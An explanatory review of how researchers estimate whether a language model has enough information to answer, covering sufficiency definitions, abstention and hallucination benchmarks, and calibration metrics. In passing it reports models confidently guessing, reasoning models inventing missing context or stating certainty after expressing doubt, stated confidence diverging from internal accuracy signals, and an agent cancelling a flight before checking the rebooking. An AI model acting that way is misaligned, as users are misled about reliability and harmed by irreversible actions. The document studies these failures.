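# Estimating whether a language model has enough information to answer: internal probes, stated confidence and sampled answers

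## What it means for a model to have enough information

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer almost any question, whether or not the user has given them enough information to answer it well. At every turn of a conversation, a model can answer, ask for more information, or decline. *Sufficiency* refers to whether the available information is enough for the answer. Researchers estimate it from what a model writes or from the numbers it computes along the way, and they do not all mean the same thing by "enough".

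A model can give the right answer without having enough information to determine it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, built dialogues in which one player holds a secret city and the other tries to name it. In one dialogue, four questions establish that the city is in Asia, inland, tropical, and in Southeast Asia. The secret city is Bogor, in Indonesia. A model that answers "Bogor" at this point is right by luck, because Chiang Mai, Vientiane and Bandung fit every clue just as well.

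A fifth clue, that the city has a botanical garden founded in 1817 under Dutch rule, would leave only Bogor. A model that didn't learn about Bogor's garden in training may still answer "Bandung", even though the clues are enough to identify the city. So a single answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence of whether the information was enough.

Zhang and colleagues tried to keep luck out when they built the dialogues. The model playing the guesser had to state at each turn whether other answers were still plausible, and a dialogue ended only when it both named the right city and certified that nothing else fitted. (That certificate is itself a model's opinion, so it can be wrong too.)

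### Why an answer goes wrong

A model can answer wrongly because the question is underspecified, because the text it was given lacks something, or because of a gap in the model itself. Asking the user a question reliably fixes only the first problem.

A question is underspecified when it leaves out information needed to choose between several possible answers. Bogor after four clues is one example. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious one, in which a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give her. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner didn't mention. The owner knows the weight or can measure it with a bathroom scale, so the model can get it by asking.

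Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search program fetches. Suppose someone asks which role a film's lead actress played in a certain sitcom, and the documents list actresses without their roles. The question is clear, but the documents lack a fact needed to answer it. A second search may help. Asking the user for the fact is mostly pointless, since the user asked in order to find out, but it can help when the user has the missing document, such as a doctor who has the lab result.

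A model may also lack the knowledge or reasoning ability to answer. Zhang and colleagues test this with quiz questions whose opening clue in principle identifies one answer, though few players could name it from that clue. Further hints make these questions easier, but a user who could supply them would seldom need to ask. The practical options are a tool, a stronger model or a response of "I don't know". Kirichenko and colleagues also separate out questions that have no agreed answer, where further detail doesn't help.

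These failures look alike in the output because each produces a fluent, wrong sentence. A system that asks the user a question whenever its confidence is low will therefore ask many useless ones.

### Four working definitions

**The information entails one answer.** *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it. For hard cases, it adds that a context supporting several answers is sufficient only if it also gives the means to tell them apart. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to determine Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It is enough if the context also says that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. An outdated web page can be sufficient even if its answer is wrong, so people can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer.

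The definition is least clear about background knowledge. A labeller may rely on common knowledge, such as the fact that no train runs from Texas to France, but a context can count as insufficient if it requires *specialised* knowledge that it does not supply. The example of the botanical garden of 1817 is a borderline case.

**A required set of facts or constraints is complete.** Someone lists in advance what the answer needs, and the information is sufficient once every item is present. For the dog, the list is the dose per kilogram and the weight. Kirichenko and colleagues used the same idea in reverse by deleting everything before the final question from mathematics problems. This definition is easy to score, but its accuracy depends on the list. If the list for the city game were continent, coast, climate and region, four clues would complete it while Chiang Mai was still a possible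 answer.

**The model has read the passage that contains the answer.** This definition is attractive because a computer can check it with a string search. Joren and colleagues tested a similar criterion, whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the context, on 115 question-and-context pairs that people had labelled for sufficiency. The string search matched the labels on 80.9% of pairs, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched them on 93.0%. Of the contexts the search accepted, 13% were insufficient, and it missed 24% of the sufficient ones. The search can fail because the answer's wording appears in a passage for an unrelated reason, or because the answer follows from text that doesn't state it.

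**This particular model would answer correctly.** Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, start from an *evidence state*, a question together with the particular facts the model has seen so far. Its sufficiency is the model's own chance of success:

$$p^*(x) = \Pr[\text{an answer sampled from evidence state } x \text{ is correct}]$$

Researchers estimate whether a model has enough information by sampling repeated answers, grading each against the known solution and taking the fraction correct. By this measure, sufficiency is a matter of degree, and the same evidence can be enough for one model but not for another. Both properties suit a system deciding whether to answer, because that decision depends on how likely the answer is to be right.

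When a question is underspecified, a model's success rate can depend on which of the possible answers is the secret. A model that always answers "Bogor" to the four clues has a success rate of 100% in this game, where the secret is Bogor, and zero in a game with identical clues where the secret is Chiang Mai. The best estimate possible from the clues alone is the average success rate over such games.

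The definitions come apart even in the toy example:

| Definition | Four clues, and a model that usually guesses Bogor | Garden clue added, and a model that never learned about the garden |
|---|---|---|
| One answer entailed | Insufficient | Sufficient, if the garden counts as common knowledge |
| Required set complete | Depends on the list | Depends on the list |
| Answer passage read | Insufficient | Insufficient: no clue names Bogor |
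| This model would be right | Mostly sufficient | Insufficient |

### Right answers from insufficient context

All this would be hair-splitting if models failed whenever the context fell short. They don't. Joren and colleagues gave four models questions from three datasets along with supporting or retrieved text, and a separate model sorted the cases by sufficiency. These are the percentages of correct answers, first with sufficient and then with insufficient context:

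| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

The paper's headline result is that models answer 35–62% of questions correctly when the context is insufficient. That range describes the larger models reasonably well but not Gemma, the smallest, which got almost nothing right on two of the three datasets when the context was insufficient.

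Joren and colleagues think most of the correct answers come from knowledge the model gained in training. Some are guesses on yes/no questions, which have even odds of being right. In other cases, the context gives one of several facts needed, and the model fills in the rest from memory. Sometimes the question is ambiguous and the model picks the reading the question's author intended. Others are labelling errors. The effect remained when they removed questions that a model could already answer with no text, so recall alone does not explain it.

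The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. On the 115 hand-labelled pairs, which were chosen to be difficult, the share of correct answers from insufficient context fell to between 8% and 23%, and 15% to 40% of answers were confidently wrong. Even with sufficient context, 3% to 25% of answers were wrong, depending on the model.

A rule of declining whenever the context is insufficient would throw away many correct answers. In the insufficient cases from Musique and HotpotQA, more than half of GPT-4o's attempts were correct. The rule would also let through errors that models make when the context is sufficient. Models decline less often when they are given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop occurs because the documents supply information the models need.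 Joren and colleagues suspect that having any context, relevant or not, also makes models more confident.

### From logits to confidence

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, the *logit*. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

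$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the *temperature*, which whoever runs the model can set. Suppose that only Bogor, Chiang Mai and Vientiane remain possible after four clues, that each name is one token, and that their logits are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Bogor's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at a temperature of 2. Sampling means drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. At temperature zero, by convention, the model always picks the most probable token.

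The 67% is the probability the model assigns to "Bogor" as the next piece of text, which need not equal the chance that Bogor is correct. It reflects how often the name occurs in the training data as well as how well it fits the clues. Changing the temperature also changes it, without affecting whether Bogor is correct.

The model passes the text through a stack of layers before producing logits. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of numbers long. These lists are called *hidden states*, or activations. The model computes the logits from the last layer's hidden states. A hidden state can contain information that never appears in the written answer.

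Researchers take four kinds of signal from the model. *Verbalised confidence* is the number or phrase the model writes when someone asks how sure it is that the answer is Bogor. *Sampled confidence* is the share of, say, twenty independent answers that are Bogor. A *logit-based probe* gives the model a forced-choice question and uses the probability of one answer letter as the score. In Zhang and colleagues' P(Sufficient), the question is whether the clues leave Bogor as the only answer. Li and colleagues train a similar probability to match the model's success rate. A *hidden-state probe* is a small classifier trained on the model's activations.

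Anyone who can chat with a model can collect its stated confidence or sample several answers. Logit-based probes need token probabilities and hidden-state probes need activations, which is why much of the research uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### How often models answer when they should not

The firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that puts a number on guessing. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, models face hard factual questions on 42 topics with no documents and no tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if confident, and that declining is better than a wrong answer. The *hallucination rate* is then

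$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{partially correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{declined}}$$

so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

In the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have hallucination rates of 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark overall, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of questions wrong. Those wrong answers make up roughly 57% of the 21% of questions it does not get right. This 57% is its hallucination rate, and it means that even the leading model guesses more often than not when it doesn't know the answer.

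A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

Models have improved since Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark in November 2025, mostly in knowledge. At launch, the best net score was 4.8 and no model got more than 39% of the questions right. Claude Fable 5.2 scores far higher on both measures, even though the test is now harder. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, and added new ones. The decline in guessing is less clear. Grok 4 and GPT-5, the two most accurate models at launch, had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, compared with roughly 57% for Claude Fable 5.2, but these rates are only loosely comparable because the questions changed.

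AA-Omniscience questions are unambiguous by design, so the benchmark tests for missing knowledge. A model could do well on it and still answer "Bogor" prematurely, after four clues. AbstentionBench comes closer to testing for that kind of error. Kirichenko and colleagues ran 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including underspecified ones, and counted how often the models abstained by declining, asking for clarification or flagging what was missing. Larger models did little better than small ones. On MediQ, a medical dataset, the models almost never abstained.

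Training models to reason, by writing out a long chain of thought before they answer, cut abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The models often invented the missing context, or expressed doubt in the chain of thought and then gave a definite answer. The 24% comes from two reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts, all now old, so the exact figure is only a rough guide. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models fail to abstain, even though their internal states indicate whether a problem is solvable. If this holds up, the problem is partly that the models' answers don't reflect this internal information, and a probe might be able to read it directly.

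Newer models still have this problem. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, the latest from spring 2026, as agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a task. Each of the 263 tasks has two nearly identical versions, one where the agent should act and one where it should refuse or ask, and the agent scores only if it gets both right. Acting at random would earn at most 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. In one kind of failure, an agent cancels a traveller's flight before finding that the rebooking cannot go through.

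## How a confidence signal is scored as information arrives

To score a confidence signal, researchers grade a model's answers and compare the grades with the model's confidence in each answer. They measure *calibration*, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy, and *discrimination*, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. If a signal is well calibrated, answers given 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A signal can have either property without the other. Both are harder to measure in a conversation, where the model faces the same question repeatedly with a little more information each time.

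### Calibration and ranking

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of these are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.5, and one of these is right.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, measures the gap in each bin $B_k$, and weights it by the bin's share of the answers:

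$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

In the example, the gaps are 0.1 (0.9 against 0.8) and 0.3 (0.5 against 0.2). Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.2, where zero is perfect.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the wrong one contributes 0.81, and the five answers at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each. The total is 2.1, so the Brier score is 0.21. Lower is better. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the confidence is $c$, the expected squared difference is

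$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the confidence, and it is smallest when $c = p$. A model therefore gets its best expected Brier score by reporting the true chance.

*AUROC* is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on how the answers are ordered by confidence. The example has 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 1, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25, or 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

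The table shows what happens if the ten answers stay the same and only the two confidence values change:

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Values of 0.99 and 0.95 rank the answers as well as 0.8 and 0.2 do, but they are badly calibrated. A constant 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to trust. ECE alone can't distinguish it from the much better pair of 0.8 and 0.2.

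On a finite sample, always predicting the overall accuracy can even get a better ECE than honest prediction. Honest predictions are spread over many bins, and the measured accuracy in each bin differs from its true value by chance, which raises their ECE. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that the constant prediction does at least as well as honest prediction on ECE and the other calibration measures then in use.

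The Brier score is harder to game because it combines both properties. It equals a calibration error, minus *resolution*, plus a constant that depends only on overall accuracy. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy lies from the overall accuracy. For the original ten answers, the score is 0.05 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.21.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers, 0.033 against 0.068, because it stayed near the overall accuracy. But agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. ECE also depended on the number of bins, rising from 0.034 to 0.050 for a hidden-state probe when they used fifteen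 bins instead of ten.

Calibration also depends on which questions are in the test. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and reports a confidence of 0.7 on every question. It is perfectly calibrated on an even mixture, overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) raise this as a general objection to using calibration as the main test of confidence.

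### What changes in a conversation

A conversation is a mixture of this kind, since a question is usually hard at the first turn and easier by the last. One remedy is to compute ECE separately for each turn. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind the city game, did this with trivia questions. After each answer, the researchers tried to talk the model out of it. For Llama 3.1 8B, with confidence taken from the probability of the answer's text, ECE was 6.4% at the first turn and 26.4% at the second. With all turns pooled it was 9.4%, which hides most of the increase at the second turn.

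The model's answer can also change between turns. If it says "Bandung" after three clues and "Bogor" after four, its confidence at those turns refers to different cities. Zhang and colleagues, who built the city game, therefore measured confidence in the model's current answer and in the true answer separately, though only the first can be measured in a working system, where the true answer isn't known.

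Pooling also distorts AUROC. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten have a score of 1. One answer to the second is right, and all ten have a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5 because right and wrong answers have the same score. In the paper's experiments on five reasoning models, certainty computed from token probabilities was consistently better at picking out easy questions than right answers to the same question.

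The calculation is the same if the twenty answers come from two dialogues. A signal that is higher for easy cities can have a high AUROC even if it doesn't change as the clues arrive.

### InfoECE: comparing averages at each stage

Zhang and colleagues proposed a calibration measure, *InfoECE*, that groups answers by how far the dialogue has progressed. Turn $i$ of a dialogue with $L$ turns has the information level $i/L$, so turn 2 of 4 and turn 4 of 8 both sit at 0.5. The evaluator divides the levels into $B$ bins, takes the mean confidence and mean accuracy in each, and averages the gaps:

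$$\text{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Ordinary ECE groups answers by similar confidence, while InfoECE groups them by stage, whatever their confidence, which makes a low score easier to achieve. Suppose two dialogues are at the halfway point, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. If confidence is 0.5 in both, mean confidence and mean accuracy are both 0.5, so the gap is zero. The gap is also zero if confidence is 1 for the wrong answer and 0 for the right one, but ordinary ECE would then be 1, the worst possible score.

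Given enough dialogues, a signal that is calibrated at every stage must have an InfoECE near zero, so a high InfoECE is good evidence that a signal is miscalibrated. A low InfoECE is only weak evidence of calibration.

The information level can't be computed until the dialogue ends, because $L$ isn't known before then, so a live system can't tell whether turn 4 is halfway through or the last turn. The level also rises by the same amount each turn, even though some turns reveal much more than others. The clue "Asia" leaves hundreds of possible cities, while a clue about Bogor's botanical garden may leave only one.

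### Kendall's tau: whether confidence rises

Zhang and colleagues also wanted confidence to rise as useful information accumulates. They measured this with *Kendall's tau*, which compares every pair of turns in a dialogue. A pair is concordant if the later turn has higher confidence and discordant if it has lower confidence:

$$\tau = \frac{N_{\text{concordant}} - N_{\text{discordant}}}{L(L-1)/2}$$

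Tau is then averaged over dialogues. Suppose confidence over five turns is 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Of the ten pairs, nine are concordant and one is discordant (0.4 followed by 0.3), so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Tied pairs add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator. If the third value were 0.4, tau would be 0.9. A model that gives 95% confidence at every turn has a tau of zero.

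Tau doesn't depend on the size of each change, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.54 in steps of 0.01 gets the maximum score of 1. A turn counter that reports 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 regardless of the clues also scores 1. If the first four clues are useless and the fifth settles the question, the model's chance of success is 0, 0, 0, 0 and then 1. Confidence that matches these values exactly has four concordant pairs and six ties, so its tau is only 0.4, lower than the turn counter's.

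A good clue can also correctly lower confidence. Suppose a model gives Bogor a 60% chance and four other cities 10% each, and the next clue rules out Bogor. Each remaining city now has a 25% chance, so confidence in the best guess falls from 60% to 25%. The *martingale property* in probability theory is that a rational reasoner's expected future belief in a fixed claim equals its current belief. If a reasoner expects its confidence in Bogor to rise, it should raise that confidence now. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests for this property by checking whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction in which that belief will move.

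Tau is still meaningful despite the martingale property, because even a perfect reasoner's confidence in its current best guess tends to rise as possibilities disappear, and because Zhang and colleagues kept only dialogues that ended in a solution. But this confidence rises on average, not at every turn, so a tau of 1 is the wrong target.

A signal can score perfectly on both InfoECE and tau without measuring whether a particular set of clues is enough. A lookup table that gives each dialogue the average accuracy at its information level has an InfoECE of zero, and a tau of 1 if accuracy rises steadily with information. But it gives the same value to every dialogue at a given level, regardless of the clues.

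### Control turns and comparisons within one problem

Zhang and colleagues tested whether confidence signals track information or just rise with each turn. They replaced a real clue with a *placebo*, an exchange such as "Does the city contain buildings?" answered "Yes", and compared confidence before the turn, after the placebo and after the real clue. A signal that tracks information should change only after the real clue, while one that depends only on the number of turns rises equally after either.

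Confidence can drift over a conversation, and the direction varies by model. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell significantly between the first and fifth turns, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. Without a control, an evaluator could mistake such drift for a response to evidence.

A placebo can't expose a signal that rises with the number of *relevant* facts, whether or not they settle the question. To detect that, researchers need to compare different evidence for the same problem. Matta and colleagues did this with questions that take two steps, such as naming the spouse of a film's director. They reasoned that confidence should not fall when the model is given the answer to the first step, because less work remains. Sampled confidence from a Qwen reasoning model fell on 31% of questions.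 Confidence scores that stayed near 1 for almost any question broke the rule only 4.9% of the time, because they had little room to move.

The 31% figure probably overstates the incoherence. A model might wrongly believe that a famous director made the film, and know whom that director married. If it then learns that the real director is obscure, it should become less confident. Some drops in confidence will also be noise, since each question has sixteen sampled answers. A fairer test would compare each change in confidence with the change in the model's actual chance of answering correctly.

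### Splitting the error

Li and colleagues provide that comparison. They build several evidence states for each problem. If $p_s$ is the model's success rate in state $s$ and $c_s$ is its confidence there, the mismatch between two states is

$$\delta_{st} = (c_t - c_s) - (p_t - p_s)$$

It is zero when confidence changes by exactly as much as success does. For a problem with $m$ states, the mean squared error of the confidence splits into two parts:

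$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_s (c_s - p_s)^2 = (\bar c - \bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{s,t}\delta_{st}^2$$

The bars denote averages over the problem's states, and the last sum runs over all ordered pairs of states. The term $(\bar c - \bar p)^2$ is the error in the problem's average, which is small if the signal reflects how hard the problem is overall. The sum over pairs is the error in how confidence changes with the evidence. For a whole test set, Li and colleagues average both sides over problems, weighting each problem by its number of states.

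To prove this, let $\varepsilon_s = c_s - p_s$ be the error in state $s$. The mean squared error equals the square of the mean error, $(\bar c - \bar p)^2$, plus the variance of the errors. That variance is half the average squared difference between two errors, taken over all ordered pairs of states. The difference $\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_s$ is $\delta_{st}$ with its terms rearranged.

Here is an invented case from the city game:

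| Evidence state | Success rate | Confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clue | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Four clues | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Garden clue added | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The mean squared error is (0.04 + 0.16 + 0)/3, or 0.067. The average error is 0.2, and its square contributes 0.04 of that total. The mismatches between pairs of states are 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. Their squares sum to 0.24, or 0.48 when each pair is counted in both orders. Dividing 0.48 by $2 \times 3^2 = 18$ gives the remaining 0.027.

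Replacing the confidence with a constant 0.4, the problem's average success rate, removes the error in the average but raises the error in the changes to 0.127, the variance of the success rates. No other constant would make the error in the changes smaller. A signal that gives every problem its own average success rate is perfectly calibrated over the test set, even though it never changes as evidence arrives.

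Comparing Li and colleagues' Brier scores with those from other studies requires some care, because Li and colleagues measure squared distance from a success rate based on ten answers rather than from one right or wrong outcome. Even a perfect signal has an expected score of $p(1-p)/10$ on this scale, compared with $p(1-p)$ on the usual one. For a question the model gets right half the time, these scores are 0.025 and 0.25.

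### The change correlation

The Brier score mixes both kinds of error, so Li and colleagues add a measure for changes alone. The *change correlation* takes every pair of states of the same problem in which state $t$ has more evidence than state $s$, and correlates the change in confidence with the change in the measured success rate $\hat p$:

$$\rho_\Delta = \text{Corr}\bigl(c_t - c_s,\ \hat p_t - \hat p_s\bigr)$$

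A correlation subtracts the average change, so a signal that rises by the same amount for every pair gets no credit.

A signal that only counts steps can still get a positive score. In the table above, confidence rises by 0.3 at each step, as a counter's would. Over the three pairs, confidence changes by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, while success changes by 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7. The correlation is 0.61, because the pair that spans both steps has the largest change in both confidence and success.

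The change correlation also doesn't depend on scale, since halving every change in confidence leaves it the same. Li and colleagues therefore also report the average absolute mismatch, $|\delta_{st}|$. A signal that hardly changes does well on this measure when the success rate hardly changes. On a set of emergency-department cases, the success rate of the model Kimi K2.6 changed by at most 0.1 in about three quarters of the pairs. Its stated confidence had the smallest average mismatch of the four signals tested, but also the lowest change correlation, 0.25.

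Li and colleagues hold the amount of evidence fixed so that a signal can't succeed just by counting paragraphs. They use questions that need three supporting paragraphs, show the model two of them, and replace the third with a related but unhelpful one. A signal that only counts paragraphs, or even relevant paragraphs, gives the same score whichever one is missing, although the model's success depends heavily on which one it is.

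## Confidence the model states in words or numbers

The simplest way to learn how confident a model is, is to ask it. But the reply depends on when the request comes and what it asks about. Here are four versions, written for the city game:

| Timing | Prompt | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| After an answer | "You answered Bogor. How likely is that to be right, from 0 to 100?" | Whether this answer is correct |
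| After reasoning | "Reason, answer, list what could be wrong, then give a confidence from 0 to 1." | Whether this answer is correct |
| Before any answer | "Don't name the city yet. How likely are you to get it right, from 0 to 100?" | The model's chance of success |
| In place of a number | "What would you still need to know to identify the city?" | Whether the information is adequate |

The last prompt can separate two cases that a confidence number can't, because the number should be low in both. A model that has the botanical garden clue but never learned where the garden is should reply that no clue is missing, while a model given only four clues should name something to ask for.

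In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) shows the model its own answer in a separate call and asks for a number up to 100 or one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model reason, answer, describe specific things that could be wrong, and then give a number. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) ask for the number first and tell the model not to solve the problem. Li and colleagues also ask beforehand, but about the chance of answering correctly from the information available, which comes closest to their own definition of sufficiency.

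### The number and the probability of writing it

A model writes a confidence score such as "80" by sampling tokens, as it does any other text. Suppose that, after answering "Bogor", it has a 60% chance of writing "80", a 25% chance of writing "90" and a 15% chance of writing "50". If it writes "80", that number is its stated confidence in the answer "Bogor", while the 60% is the chance that it would write "80". Li and colleagues see this ambiguity as a weakness of stated confidence, since it is unclear which of the two figures to trust.

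Averaging over the possible numbers gives 78, which depends less on chance than a single draw does. Miao and Ungar average fifty samples per question when they test their method. The benefit may be small. When Damani and colleagues averaged several confidence analyses of the same answer, the Brier score improved only modestly, because the numbers rarely differed much.

Averaging doesn't help if a model nearly always gives the same confidence score. In Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 31B, answering without reasoning, got fewer than half the questions right on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, yet more than 98% of its confidence scores were 100. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B got 63% of trivia questions right but mostly gave confidence scores of 8 or above out of 10.

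Training probably explains much of this. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite earlier work that points to training text, which favours confident expressions. They also cite a bias in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's replies during training, which tend to give higher scores to replies that state high confidence. Miao and Ungar's figures fit this explanation for two of their three model families. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no chat training, had an average confidence of at most 52 on every dataset, while the chat version averaged 88. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average rose from at most 67 to 88, but for Mistral 7B it hardly changed.

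Reinforcement learning can worsen overconfidence. The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. After Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B this way, almost all its stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1.

### What the number predicts

Kumaran tested whether a model's stated confidence better predicts whether its answer is correct or whether the model will stand by that answer. The model answers a question and rates its confidence, without being told that another task will follow. Later it is given the question and its answer again, and chooses between giving the answer to a user and abstaining. The standard prompt for this choice warns that some questions have no correct option and that it is better to be safe.

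The comparison signal is the probability the model gave to its chosen option, computed from the logits with a temperature fitted on separate questions. For each signal, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones and another for separating answers the model kept from answers it withheld. The table covers Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, all answering without reasoning, on two multiple-choice datasets:

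| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Median advantage in predicting abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |
| Stated label | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| Option probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 |

The median for stated numbers excludes Gemma 4, which almost always stated 100. In four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, stated labels also predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median advantage of 0.16. But for these models, token probabilities did not clearly predict correctness better than stated confidence, which did better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran had both. A reasoning model's answer is often settled before the model writes it, so the probability of the final token carries little information.

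Kumaran tested whether the main result could arise simply because a model abstains whenever its estimate of being right falls below some threshold. Such an estimate would predict abstention very well, however badly it predicted correctness. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that option probability could account for. What remained of the stated labels still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness only at chance level, with an AUROC of 0.49. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component, a readiness to commit, which doesn't come from evidence about the answer.

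That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Suppose a model makes a real but inaccurate estimate of its chance of being right, then uses it both to state a number and to decide whether to abstain. The errors in the estimate would predict abstention but be unrelated to correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. Under either explanation, a high number is better evidence that the model will stick to its answer than that the answer is right.

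The model's activations support the same conclusion. Kumaran trained two simple classifiers on Gemma 4's hidden states just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt about abstaining. The classifier for the later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, while the one for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had an answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appears after the model has an answer. Changing the activations by adding a pattern specific to stated confidence also changed how often Gemma 4 abstained, so the link is more than a correlation.

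Miao and Ungar tested whether accuracy and stated confidence could be predicted from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. For each model, they sampled fifty answers per question, using prompts that didn't mention confidence, and fitted a weighted sum of the activations to the share of answers that were correct. In separate prompts, they asked only for the model's confidence and fitted a second weighted sum to the number it stated. In Qwen, the first sum explained 55% of the variance in accuracy on new questions, and the second explained 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

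Each set of weights defines a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Qwen, the cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar infer that the model has usable information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when it states its confidence as a number.

The evidence for a complete separation is weaker than that cosine suggests. Two perpendicular directions can still carry related information, because activations may vary along both at once. The cosine also depends on the method used to compute the directions, and it rose to 0.26 at one layer when Miao and Ungar used the difference between average activations for high and low values.

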